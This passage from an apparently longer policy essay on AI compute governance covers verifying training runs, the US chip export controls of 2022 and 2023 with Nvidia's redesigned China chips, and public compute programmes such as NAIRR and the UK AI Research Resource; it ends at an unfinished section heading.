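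Collusion requires more people to keep a secret. Baker and colleagues propose protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using intelligence agencies, all of which governments could begin without new technology. They also suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report suspicious activity, to help establish who was responsible for a violation. A company that kept quiet about its customer might be an accomplice, while one that reported the customer would probably be innocent. How well these measures work would depend on how many people were involved and how loyal they were, which nobody can calculate the way Shavit calculated the number of inspections needed.

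Shavit's scheme deliberately excludes small training runs. Unregistered older chips and consumer graphics cards can always supply some compute, so inspectors cannot rule out secret runs below a minimum size. Someone could also give an existing model a dangerous ability with a little further training. Baker and colleagues accept a similar limit and consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Their sensors would be subject to error, which matters more as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

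Kimpson's probe suggests that sensors can detect even a few seconds of training on a single chip. The obstacle is how many chips inspectors would have to attach them to. Shavit thought that extending such monitoring to personal computers would be ethically unacceptable.

### When most of the training is inference

Shavit's scheme works best for a model that learns from a fixed collection of text. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model produces its own training data during training, and generating the answers can take more compute than updating the weights.

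A developer cannot commit in advance to data that the model generates during training, because that data does not exist when the run begins. Shavit recognised this problem but had no solution. Liu and Sharma's system partly avoids it by recording each batch of data when it is used. But inspectors would also have to check that the model generated the recorded answers. The same model can answer the same question differently on two machines, because a tiny rounding difference can change one word, and every later word depends on it. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation, while Cankaya and colleagues leave the exact reproduction of a model's answers to other researchers.

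Random snapshots would still work fairly well if many of a run's chips generated answers instead of updating the weights. Chips that generate answers also hold the model's weights, and Shavit suggested that inspectors could verify inference from snapshots in much the same way as training. However, inspectors would have to count these chips as part of the run. If 80% of the chips in the PaLM-sized run generated answers and inspectors recognised only the other 20%, about 198 chips, as evidence of training, they would need about 1,230 inspections a month instead of 244.

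Power sensors are more likely to miss a reinforcement learning run. A developer can generate answers on one group of chips and update the weights on another, so most chips in the run never perform weight updates, the step that Gargiulo and Kulp found easiest to recognise. In their experiments, filling the gaps between updates with inference slowed training because the inference was a decoy. In reinforcement learning the inference is useful work, so it disguises the run without slowing it. Kimpson's monitor would have the same problem if the owner had declared that the chips would run inference. A meter for the whole data centre might also miss the run, because the power use of chips that spend minutes generating answers between updates does not rise and fall regularly once a second.

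Inspectors would then need to know where the answers went. Answers for customers leave the data centre, while those used for training can stay inside. If the sensors showed thousands of chips running inference and the gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues recorded little outgoing text, inspectors could demand the transcripts for that period. A developer might reply that its own AI agents had been writing software inside the data centre, work that would also use a lot of inference and send out little text.

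## The October 2022 export controls and what they changed

On October 7, 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the tools for making them. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* describes this as the most expansive export control action in decades. Verification schemes, by contrast, would let a rival country keep its AI chips as long as it proved what it was doing with them.

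Three weeks before the controls, President Biden's national security adviser explained the thinking behind them. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He said that year's controls on Russia had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces as well as deny it a technology.

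A government that wants oversight of AI worries about chips whose owners might use them to train a dangerous model, while one that wants the largest possible lead over a rival sees any advanced chip the rival obtains as a loss, however it is used.

### Chips, software, machines and components

Part of the October policy became public at the start of September 2022, when news broke that the Commerce Department had stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. Critics objected that Chinese chip designers would win those customers and use the revenue to catch up. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), thought this objection would have been sound if the policy had only banned chip sales. But in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, he argued that the October rules had four parts, three of which stopped Chinese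 companies from taking advantage of the ban.

The chip restriction requires a licence to export any chip above a performance limit to China. BIS reviews most applications with a presumption of denial, so the requirement works as a ban. According to an estimate Allen cites, Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China, partly because its customers relied on CUDA, the company's software for programming its chips.

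Chinese companies could still design their own AI chips. Engineers lay out the billions of transistors on a chip with electronic design automation software, and the three companies that lead this market have most of their staff in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls also cover certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. A Chinese company that uses American software to design a chip above the limit therefore needs a US licence to have TSMC make it. Pirating the software does not remove this requirement, because TSMC's factories also depend on American machines.

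The rules also cut off American machines for advanced production in China, since a factory there might make the chip instead. For logic chips, the restriction begins at the 16- and 14-nanometre generations. SMIC had only just started mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, eight years after Intel. Americans also need a licence to support such production, which matters because the machines need regular servicing by their makers' engineers. Alan Estevez, who led BIS, said in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that he was going after only people who made decisions or worked on the production lines, not "the billing clerk".

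Finally, China might build chipmaking machines itself, so the rules also restrict the components it would need. Allen considered this the most durable American advantage, because China would have to reproduce seventy years of work by the American chip industry.

The machine restrictions could not stay effective without cooperation from other countries. Estevez said that only American companies made the 11 or so types of machine on the new list, but that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could develop their own versions over time. The United States acted before reaching an agreement with its allies, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions in 2023.

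### Why the rules cover civilian buyers

Earlier controls had tried to distinguish between China's armed forces and its businesses. After the Obama administration blocked sales of Intel's best Xeon processors to a Chinese military university in 2015, the university bought them through shell companies and used them to build new supercomputers, according to Allen.

China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove barriers between civilian technology and the armed forces. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that this policy made it harder to tell which goods were meant for military use. BIS listed nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, military planning and mass surveillance among the uses it wanted to prevent. The chip restriction therefore applies to every buyer in China, and BIS expected it to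 produce 1,600 extra licence applications a year.

The 2015 case is good evidence that controls on named military buyers fail. It is weaker evidence that a ban on a whole country would work, because a shell company can also buy chips outside China and send them there.

Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked Estevez whether BIS had weighed the harm to China's economy, which might exceed the harm to its military. Estevez said this could be a consideration, but national security would override it. He denied that the United States was trying to destroy China's economy, and pointed out that Chinese factories could still make simpler chips for cars and washing machines. Allen, who supported the rules, described them more bluntly as "strangling with an intent to kill" large parts of China's technology industry. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since the rules targeted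 military AI by denying the best chips to everyone in China.

### The chip test

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it met both of these conditions:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, adding both directions together;
- it scored 4,800 or more on the measure that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies peak speed by bits per operation.

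Allen gives the limits as 300 trillion operations per second and 600 gigabytes a second. A technical note in the rule shows how his first figure relates to the official one:

16 bits × 300 trillion operations per second = 4,800

8 bits × 600 trillion operations per second = 4,800

Allen's figure is therefore right for 16-bit operations. A chip that performed 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and was no faster in other formats, would reach only half the limit.

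The limit closely matches Nvidia's A100, which has a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second and performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992. Allen expected the government to keep the limit fixed while chips elsewhere improved, so that China would fall further behind. The H100, which Nvidia was bringing to market, already scored about 15,800.

According to Allen, the link-speed condition was meant to limit the controls to chips that work together in data centres. A games console also needs a fast parallel processor, but one that does not need to exchange data with thousands of others.

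### The A800, the H800 and the rule of October 2023

The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one feature. By November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. A spokesperson said the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit (Euronews, 2022). The second assurance was necessary because the rule also covered chips that a buyer could reprogram to exceed the limit.

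The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023. TechPowerUp reported that its links ran at 300 gigabytes a second, half the speed of the equivalent H100. The redesign protected hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue for Nvidia, according to Fortune (2023).

Slower links may lengthen a training run only slightly. If a run on A100s spends 10% of its time waiting for data to move between chips, and that waiting takes 1.5 times as long on A800s, the whole run takes 0.90 + 0.15 = 1.05 times as long. A developer could make up most of the difference by buying about 5% more chips. If links ran at half the A100's speed, the run would take 10% longer.

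In principle, another part of the 2022 rule limited large clusters of A800s. Suppliers needed a licence if they knew a chip would go into a Chinese supercomputer, which the rule defined as a system capable of 10¹⁷ 64-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. About 5,100 A800s would reach that speed. But one commenter told BIS that an owner could upgrade a smaller machine after the sale, and that suppliers would struggle to detect this.

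A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that chips below its limits could be "nearly comparable" for training AI models. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), released on October 17, dropped the link-speed condition and added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Exporters of somewhat weaker chips had to notify BIS 25 days before shipping them to China, so that officials could object.

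The density measure prevents a company from selling China twice as many chips of half the size. Half an A100 would have a TPP of about 2,500, well under the 4,800 limit, but the same density as the whole chip. CSET explains that BIS could not simply lower the TPP limit, because that would have caught older data-centre chips and gaming chips that BIS did not want to control. Under the chip test, gaming chips never need a licence, and they need a notice only if their TPP reaches 4,800.

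| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Density | Needed for China under the 2022 chip test | Needed for China under the 2023 chip test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Nothing | Licence |
| H100 | 600 or more | Up to 15,800 | Up to 19 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | Below 600 | Up to 15,800 | Up to 19 | Nothing | Licence |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 64 | About 5,300 | 8.7 | Nothing | 25 days' notice |

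Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its total processing performance of about 2,370 and performance density of about 2.9 were just low enough to avoid both the licence and the notice requirements. Since link speed was no longer a criterion for the controls, the H20 kept the H100's fastest links.

The 2023 rule also extended the controls to 43 more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Chip factories abroad had to investigate any customer's design that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory, in case it was a Chinese AI chip presented as something else.

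### How the controls changed the research

After October 2022, many researchers moved from asking whether the United States should use its leverage over the chip supply chain to studying how to enforce, repair or refine the new export controls.

Some of this work resembled legal analysis. CSET examined more than 100 chips to determine which the 2023 rule covered. It also warned that Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips from cloud providers, and expected BIS to address this within a year. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers, but the proposal stalled. Egan and Heim's proposed customer checks addressed the same gap. Fist, Heim and Schneider wrote about both smuggling and cloud rental.

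Other researchers looked for ways to sell chips with conditions attached. Shavit hoped verified limits on training could replace some of the controls. RAND's early 2024 report on mechanisms built into chips has the clearest link to the rules. Its subtitle refers to technical ways to exempt items classified under 3A090 and 4A090, the codes BIS created in October 2022 for AI chips and computers containing them. If a chip could reliably block forbidden uses, the government might let more customers buy it.

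The controls explain only part of the growth in compute research. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the rules came out, and GPT-4 the following March, and both releases drew new attention to frontier models. The effect of the rules is easier to see in which problems researchers chose. Before the rules, they had little reason to study AI chip smuggling, because Chinese companies could buy the chips legally.

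At the time, Allen called the policy "astutely targeted" but listed gaps. Chinese companies could buy extra chips for their data centres abroad and smuggle them into China. BIS lacked the money and staff for its new responsibilities, and Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips, was not on the Entity List. BIS added Cambricon in December 2022 and extended the restrictions to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in October 2023.

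Schneider and Zhang (2022), in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, questioned whether it was worth trying to stop China from making chips more advanced than 14 nanometres. A year later, CSET still considered it an open question whether restricting chips would slow China's use of AI to develop weapons.

### Did researchers shape the rules?

People moved between the research organisations and the government. Matheny and Khan had left CSET for the White House the year before the rules. Ben Buchanan, another CSET researcher, also joined the White House, as director for technology and national security and later as special adviser for AI, according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Kevin Wolf had gone the other way, from BIS to a law firm and a fellowship at CSET.

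Officials and researchers also had informal contact. Estevez told the audience at CNAS that he had phoned his host, Martijn Rasser, before taking the job, because Rasser had written that BIS was the most important agency nobody had heard of. In December 2022 Estevez spoke at CSET (*Discussion with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez*), where he said that the role and purpose of export controls had reached a "foundational inflection point", according to WTTL's *Estevez at CSET*. Both events took place after the rules came out, so they show that officials wanted to explain the policy to these researchers but don't show that the researchers had designed it.

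CSET had recommended controls on chipmaking machines, and the October rules tightened them sharply. According to Anderljung and Carlier, CSET wanted to withhold the chips themselves only from certain users, such as the Chinese state, but BIS imposed a countrywide ban. CSET's research and former staff plausibly influenced the restrictions on machines, but the broad ban on chips owes more to the government's own conclusion that narrower controls had failed.

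The influence of outside research on the 2023 revision is better documented. BIS received 43 public comments on the October 2022 rules as a whole, covering 78 topics, and published its responses. It also cited "credible open source reporting" that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS did not name the reports, so nobody can credit a particular think tank with the change.

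By 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was using language closer to that of AI safety researchers. In 2022 it had written mainly about supercomputers, weapons and AI in general, but it now referred to "frontier AI models" and large "dual-use" models with dangerous capabilities. AI companies and safety researchers had made the term "frontier AI" common that summer. BIS may have adopted it from them, but its reasons for the controls were still military.

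### Where strategy and safety agree and conflict

The strategic and safety aims both depend on a concentrated supply chain, a workable definition of an AI chip and some knowledge of where the chips go. In the 2021 list, Anderljung also gave a reason why a large American lead might itself make AI safer. Some people, he noted, expect a race to be less dangerous when the leader is further ahead, presumably because the leader can then take more care. Others might think the US government is more likely than China's to use advanced AI well. He called this the more controversial part of the case for preserving America's hold over chips.

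But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to be careful, and the chip rules did not require this. An American company could buy as many H100s as it could afford and train any model it liked. If it delayed a model for six months of testing, it would give up part of the lead that Sullivan wanted to make as large as possible. Under that aim, it is unclear when a lead would be large enough to give up some of it for safety.

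Denying chips to a rival also weakens oversight, because once the rival builds its own chip industry, the seller can no longer tell how many chips the rival has. Anderljung had warned in 2021 of this and of losing a mutual dependence that makes conflict less likely.

Anderljung's broader worry was about cooperation. In a 2021 list written with Carlier, he warned that extending export controls to cloud computing could tie compute governance too closely to national security and undermine later efforts at global governance. He asked whether the United States could credibly assure Chinese companies doing civilian work that the controls would not affect them. In October 2022 the United States instead imposed controls that did affect them. Anderljung also expected a government to react more strongly to controls on goods it saw as vital to its security. He wondered whether China yet understood how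 important advanced chips were, which the US rules would have made clear.

China retaliated by putting the American memory company Micron through a cybersecurity review and, in July 2023, restricting exports of gallium and germanium products, which chipmakers need, according to CSIS. The two governments still held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. These talks produced no agreement to count chips or verify training runs. The controls gave China a reason to distrust any American proposal to monitor its chips, but relations were already poor over trade, Taiwan and many other issues, so it is hard to say how much the controls reduced cooperation.

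### From chips to models

Muehlhauser suggested in April 2023 that export controls should also cover AI models trained with large amounts of compute. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

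A year later, on June 12, 2026, the same administration's Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order from the same month had called only for a voluntary framework, under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

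The October 2022 rules had put the burden of American AI strategy on Chinese buyers and their suppliers. The June action restrained one of the companies that gave the United States its lead. It also came much later in a model's life than chip restrictions, which can prevent training from starting. The Commerce Department could still get the models withdrawn because Anthropic had kept the weights and provided access through its own service. If Anthropic had published the weights, copies would have remained in use around the world.

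The government needed some standard for deciding which models to block from release, but it could block them without knowing how much compute they had used.

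## The case for public compute and the National AI Research Resource

Export controls and customer checks limit who can use large amounts of compute. Supporters of public compute instead object that too few people can use it. They want governments to pay for computing power and share it among universities, small companies and public bodies, so that a handful of corporations are not the only ones deciding which AI systems get built and who may examine them.

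### The compute divide

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, called uneven access to compute the "compute divide". They analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, according to *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022). They found that after the rise of deep learning in 2012, large technology companies and elite universities came to dominate AI research, while hundreds of lower-ranked universities lost ground. Their text analysis suggested that uneven access to compute was part of the reason, but this evidence is indirect because they did not measure how much hardware each institution had.

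The gap is widest in building models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from universities. The companies' share passed 90% in 2025, according to Stanford figures cited in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026). Allen and Taufer also cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, in which 85% had no budget for cloud computing and a typical researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. Training Llama 3.1 405B on four H100 GPUs would take about 750 years.

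Published research shows a much smaller gap. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,517 papers on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. Of these papers, 4,851 had senior authors at universities and 1,425 had senior authors at companies. The median accepted paper used four chips. The study found no strong link between compute and whether a paper came from a university or a company, although companies dominated the very top of the range. The chip counts are probably too low. Only about 17% of the papers gave one, and in a survey covering 140 of those papers, 46% of respondents said they had used more chips.

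Academics can publish many papers with little compute because they mostly study models that someone else has trained. Only 13% of the papers concerned pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and researchers used Meta's Llama models most. Universities still do AI research, but companies decide what kinds of large models are available for them to study.

### From a Stanford proposal to a federal plan

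In 2020 John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, co-directors of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), called for a "National Research Cloud" that would give academics computing power and government data. Other universities joined the campaign, and Congress took up the idea. A law enacted in January 2021 required the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of computer science research, to set up a task force with the White House science office. The task force would study whether and how to create a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).

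The NAIRR Task Force had 12 members, drawn equally from universities, government and private organisations. Members included Li and Andrew Moore, an executive at Google Cloud. The task force published its plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, on January 24, 2023.

The plan called for federal agencies to fund a network of at least 18 "resource providers", such as university computing centres, cloud companies and data archives, rather than a single national supercomputer. An independent organisation would connect them through one website and handle requests for computing time. At least one machine would have to be able to train a model with a trillion parameters.

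Students and researchers at American universities, non-profits and federal laboratories would have access to NAIRR, along with small businesses that held certain federal research grants. Other companies could use it only in small amounts and for research in the public interest. Someone who wanted about $1,000 of computing time, enough for a class for one term, would fill in a simple form and get an answer within two weeks. Larger requests would go to expert panels that met every quarter, and scrutiny would rise with the size of the request. Agencies could also attach computing credits to their own grants.

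The task force proposed separate zones for open research and for work with legally protected data such as medical records. An ethics board would help set the criteria for judging proposals, and every user would have to complete yearly training on privacy and civil rights.

### What the money could have bought

The plan would have cost $2.6 billion over six years, of which $2.25 billion was for the resource providers. The task force expected a provider to spend about 45% of a six-year award on equipment and 55% on running it. To turn this into computing power, assume that each H100 costs $45,000 to install: $30,000 for the chip and $15,000 for its share of the servers, network and storage. If the providers had spent the whole equipment budget on H100s, the calculation would be:

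equipment budget: $2.25 billion × 0.45 ≈ $1.01 billion

chips: $1.01 billion ÷ $45,000 ≈ 22,500 H100s

computing time: 22,500 H100s × 6 years = 135,000 H100-years

The true figure would be lower, because some of the money was for data and training materials. But the estimate fits the task force's target of 140 to 180 million hours a year on machines with four graphics chips each, which is equivalent to 64,000 to 82,000 chips running continuously. If the planners meant A100s, 22,500 H100s would do the work of about 71,000 of them.

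At 40% utilisation, 135,000 H100-years is about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for 85 training runs the size of GPT-4 but only about three the size of Grok 4. The Colossus 2 data centre could supply the same computing time in 33 days.

The plan would also have divided this compute among many sites. The task force capped each award at $200 million, including $90 million for equipment, which would buy 2,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would take more than nine months to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's, and nobody else could use it during that time. NAIRR was much better suited to large numbers of modest projects. At full capacity, it could have given 150,000 people a year the use of a four-chip machine for six weeks each. That would be a big improvement for a researcher with no chips, but it would only match what a typical academic in the 2024 survey already had, and only for part of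 the year.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review backed by about 30 countries, similarly concluded that such programmes were likely to help a lot with general access to compute but unlikely to do much about the divide in AI research and development.

### The CREATE AI Act and the pilot

Congress has not funded the plan. The CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR in law, passed the House Science Committee in September 2024 (Axios, 2024) but went no further before that Congress ended. Members reintroduced it in March 2025, and the committee approved it 29–0 on June 25, 2026 (LegiScan, *CREATE AI Act of 2025*, 2025). In September the House went into recess until after the November elections (McDaniel, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, 2026). The bill was still gaining co-sponsors in early October but had not had a recorded vote in the full House,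 according to the tracking service PolicyRisk. Even if it passes, Congress will have to approve the money separately.

NSF went ahead without the bill and launched a pilot in January 2024, with computing time and other help from companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is now turning it into a permanent programme, according to Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*.

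By September 2026, the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private partners, according to NSF. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, puts the total at about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. A team can have many members, and NSF also counts thousands of students and others as beneficiaries, but the pilot's reach is still far below the 150,000 users in the 2023 plan.

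That month NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will build the website, support users and coordinate the organisations that supply computing power. It has $7 million a year, while the task force had budgeted about $60 million a year for the equivalent body. In August NSF had also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs. Together the two commitments come to about 5% of the task force's $2.6 billion plan. NSF pays for some of the network's supercomputers from other budgets, so NAIRR has more compute than this comparison suggests, but it is still much smaller than the task force planned.

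More money would not automatically reach the researchers who have the least. NSF has long offered researchers free computing time on national computers, and Allen and Taufer found that the most research-intensive universities supplied 71% of the users from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Applying for computing time or a grant takes work, and a professor with a heavy teaching load and no support staff has less time for it than one at a university with an office for writing proposals. The task force's best answer to this problem was the quick form for small requests, which requires little more than a description of the project.

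### The British review and the reply to it

Britain followed a similar path and got its supercomputers sooner. In March 2023 an independent panel appointed by the government recommended an AI Research Resource for British researchers in its Future of Compute Review. The first stage cost £250 million and centred on two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, according to Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (2026). The government has since promised more than £1 billion to make the resource twenty times as large by 2030.

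A government-commissioned evaluation published in November 2026 called the speed of construction "remarkable". It counted 414 projects from 43 universities, and about two-fifths of all users said that access had led to a new innovation, product or service. The users' answers are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because people who have received free computing time have good reason to praise it. The evaluators also found signs that demand was starting to strain capacity, partly because the government had begun offering computing time to start-ups.

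Salmon also describes a forecast by the consultancy Technopolis that British demand will grow from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The starting figure is hard to believe. It would require about 4 million H100s running all year. Technopolis estimates that national programmes meet 15% of the demand, which would take more than 500,000 H100s, but Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips.

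Five governance researchers replied to the 2023 review soon after it came out. Jess Whittlestone worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and her co-authors were Avin, Heim, Anderljung and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. Several of them had recommended public compute in evidence to the panel, and they welcomed the proposed resource. But Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, called the review "a missed opportunity", because it gave the risks of compute-intensive AI one short paragraph and made no recommendations about them. They suggested four policies:

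- researchers who wanted larger amounts of public compute would have to meet extra requirements, such as an outside review of their system;
- AI companies would report training runs above a very high threshold, perhaps as a voluntary pilot at first, and might later need a licence for them;
- compute providers would check the identity of their very largest customers;
- the AI Research Resource would give academics access to companies' frontier models as well as to chips.

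Whittlestone and colleagues argued that such rules need only cover the compute that leading companies used for large general-purpose models, not most British computing or even most AI research. The reporting rule would therefore hardly ever have applied to the public resource itself. Isambard-AI's 5,400 chips, each about as fast as an H100, would need to run for well over a year at 40% utilisation to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold the United States chose later that year. The group was worried about risks from companies, and used the review of a national research computer mainly as an occasion to raise them.

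### Compute funds and structured access

The proposals for the public resource came from work GovAI had done the year before. A compute fund is a public programme that gives researchers computing power, either on its own machines or as credits to spend elsewhere. In *Future of Compute Review*, their evidence to the British panel, Heim and Anderljung (2022) supported the aim but worried that a fund could pay for dangerous models. They proposed two safeguards that would let a government widen access while keeping some control.

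The first was tiered access. A fund has a limited number of chips, so it already judges proposals on scientific merit. Heim and Anderljung wanted it to judge safety as well, and to demand more foresight and precaution from projects that asked for more compute. NAIRR's planners also wanted larger requests to get more scrutiny, though largely to ration computing time fairly. Enforcement is simpler than in most compute governance because researchers who want free chips have to accept the fund's conditions, but those conditions don't affect anyone who can pay for their own compute.

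The second safeguard was structured access, in which people use a model over the internet without getting a copy of it. They send requests through an application programming interface (API) to a model running on its host's computers, so the host can see what people are using it for and block some uses. Heim and Anderljung gave the example of scientists who set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least, and it generated new substances that it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. A host could program such a system to withhold any result above a set level of toxicity, but nobody can enforce that limit once someone publishes the weights.

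Structured access also reduces the compute that researchers need. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that anyone could download in 2022, needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory to run. A suitable Nvidia machine cost more than $199,000 at launch. If a fund hosted one shared copy of such a model, hundreds of university groups could experiment on it without buying that machine or training their own model. Heim and Anderljung wanted the fund to host models from companies and government departments too. Outside experts could then test, for instance, a tax authority's system for flagging suspected fraud.

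Researchers can test whether a model gives biased answers by sending it thousands of questions through an ordinary API. To learn why it does so, they may need to look at its weights or change how it was trained, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. A public host could give trusted researchers deeper access than the general public gets, but only if the model's owner agreed. No company has to share its best model with a compute fund, and one that expects embarrassing findings has a reason to refuse.

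The two safeguards do less to address Muehlhauser's worry that a national research cloud would enable more people to train dangerous models. Reviews and APIs can stop a particular misuse, but people trained on public machines can use their skills elsewhere. Supporters of NAIRR see this training as one of its main benefits.

### Would researchers do better with money?

A government that wants to help academics could give them larger grants and let them choose between chips, data and staff. Heim and Anderljung raised this option with the British panel, much as Anderljung had in 2021, but did not settle whether it would be better than providing compute. They urged the panel to ask how best to support academic AI research rather than assume that the answer was compute.

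Price is the best argument for supplying compute directly. In Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023), Russell Wald, the institute's policy director, said its research had found that government-owned computers in continuous use were seven times cheaper than subsidised commercial cloud credits. An owned machine costs much the same whether it is busy or idle, while a cloud customer pays only for the hours used. At a sevenfold difference, the government's machine is therefore cheaper as long as researchers keep it busy more than about a seventh of the time. This should be easy, since demand for NSF's existing systems was well above their capacity. A single researcher with a grant could not get the same price, because supercomputers are not sold in small shares.

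Making compute cheaper doesn't help if researchers would rather have something else. Companies compete to build the most capable model, but Heim and Anderljung thought that academics might be more interested in theoretical questions. They listed this as a possible reason to supply compute rather than cash, presumably because researchers given cash would spend too little of it on large experiments. It could equally be a reason not to supply compute, if academics are right about where they can contribute most.

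Evidence from publications does not settle the matter. Hao and colleagues found that papers from institutions with more computing power tended to attract more citations, but those institutions also have more famous researchers and better connections. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language-processing conferences. The small number of academic papers on pre-training could mean that university researchers find the subject dull or that they cannot afford it. A better test would be to let some researchers exchange their computing credits for cash and see how many did.

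The answer also depends on what public compute is for. If universities are meant to offer an alternative to the leading companies, neither larger grants nor a budget on NAIRR's scale will be enough. To check the companies' work, universities need access to finished models more than chips for training, as Whittlestone and colleagues argued. Public chips are most clearly useful for research between these two purposes, such as training a medium-sized model on data about a rare disease, where a few dozen chips can make the work possible and companies have little reason to do it.

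### Would public money strengthen the same companies?

NAIRR's sharpest critics shared its supporters' dislike of corporate power. In 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two New York research groups that study the social effects of technology, told the task force that the plan could entrench the companies it was supposed to counterbalance. If NAIRR rented its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, researchers would have more access to compute, but public money would go to those companies and academic research would come to depend on systems they controlled.

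The final plan addressed this only in part. It called for a mix of publicly owned machines and commercial cloud services, with the balance left to competitions between providers. The new organisation would also negotiate discounted contracts with one or more cloud companies. Wald wanted the task force to go further. He accepted that NAIRR might have to rely heavily on the cloud at first, but thought it should move towards government-owned computers over time because they would cost less. On the H100 estimate above, an owned chip costs about $1.90 an hour, including electricity and staff. If NAIRR had spent everything on cloud credits at seven times that price, it would have received about 19,000 H100-years instead of 135,000.

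NAIRR would have added little to the cloud companies' income. Its providers would have shared $375 million a year, while the industry's capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Dependence is a more serious concern, because researchers who learn one company's tools tend to keep using them and may hesitate to publish criticism of a company that supplies their computing time.

The pilot shows that researchers can come to depend on companies even without a rental contract. Congress had not funded a full NAIRR, so NSF relied partly on contributions from Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies. A company can stop donating more easily than it can break a contract, so researchers depended more on the companies' goodwill than they would have under the plan that AI Now and Data & Society had criticised.

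With publicly owned computers, researchers would no longer depend on a cloud company, but they would still depend on a chipmaker. Nvidia made all ten of the chip types that appeared most often in the papers Hao and colleagues studied. The task force asked for at least one experimental system with less common hardware, possibly including new kinds of AI chip, but most researchers would have kept using the chips their software was written for.

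## The case against compute as the main lever

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable AI systems, so that developers would need permission to train a frontier model. Some supporters of licensing wanted data centres to report heavy users of computing power, so officials could find anyone who trained without permission. Critics predicted that this would fail because too many people would soon be able to train powerful models, and feared that it would leave AI in the hands of a few companies and governments.

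### A few years of delay

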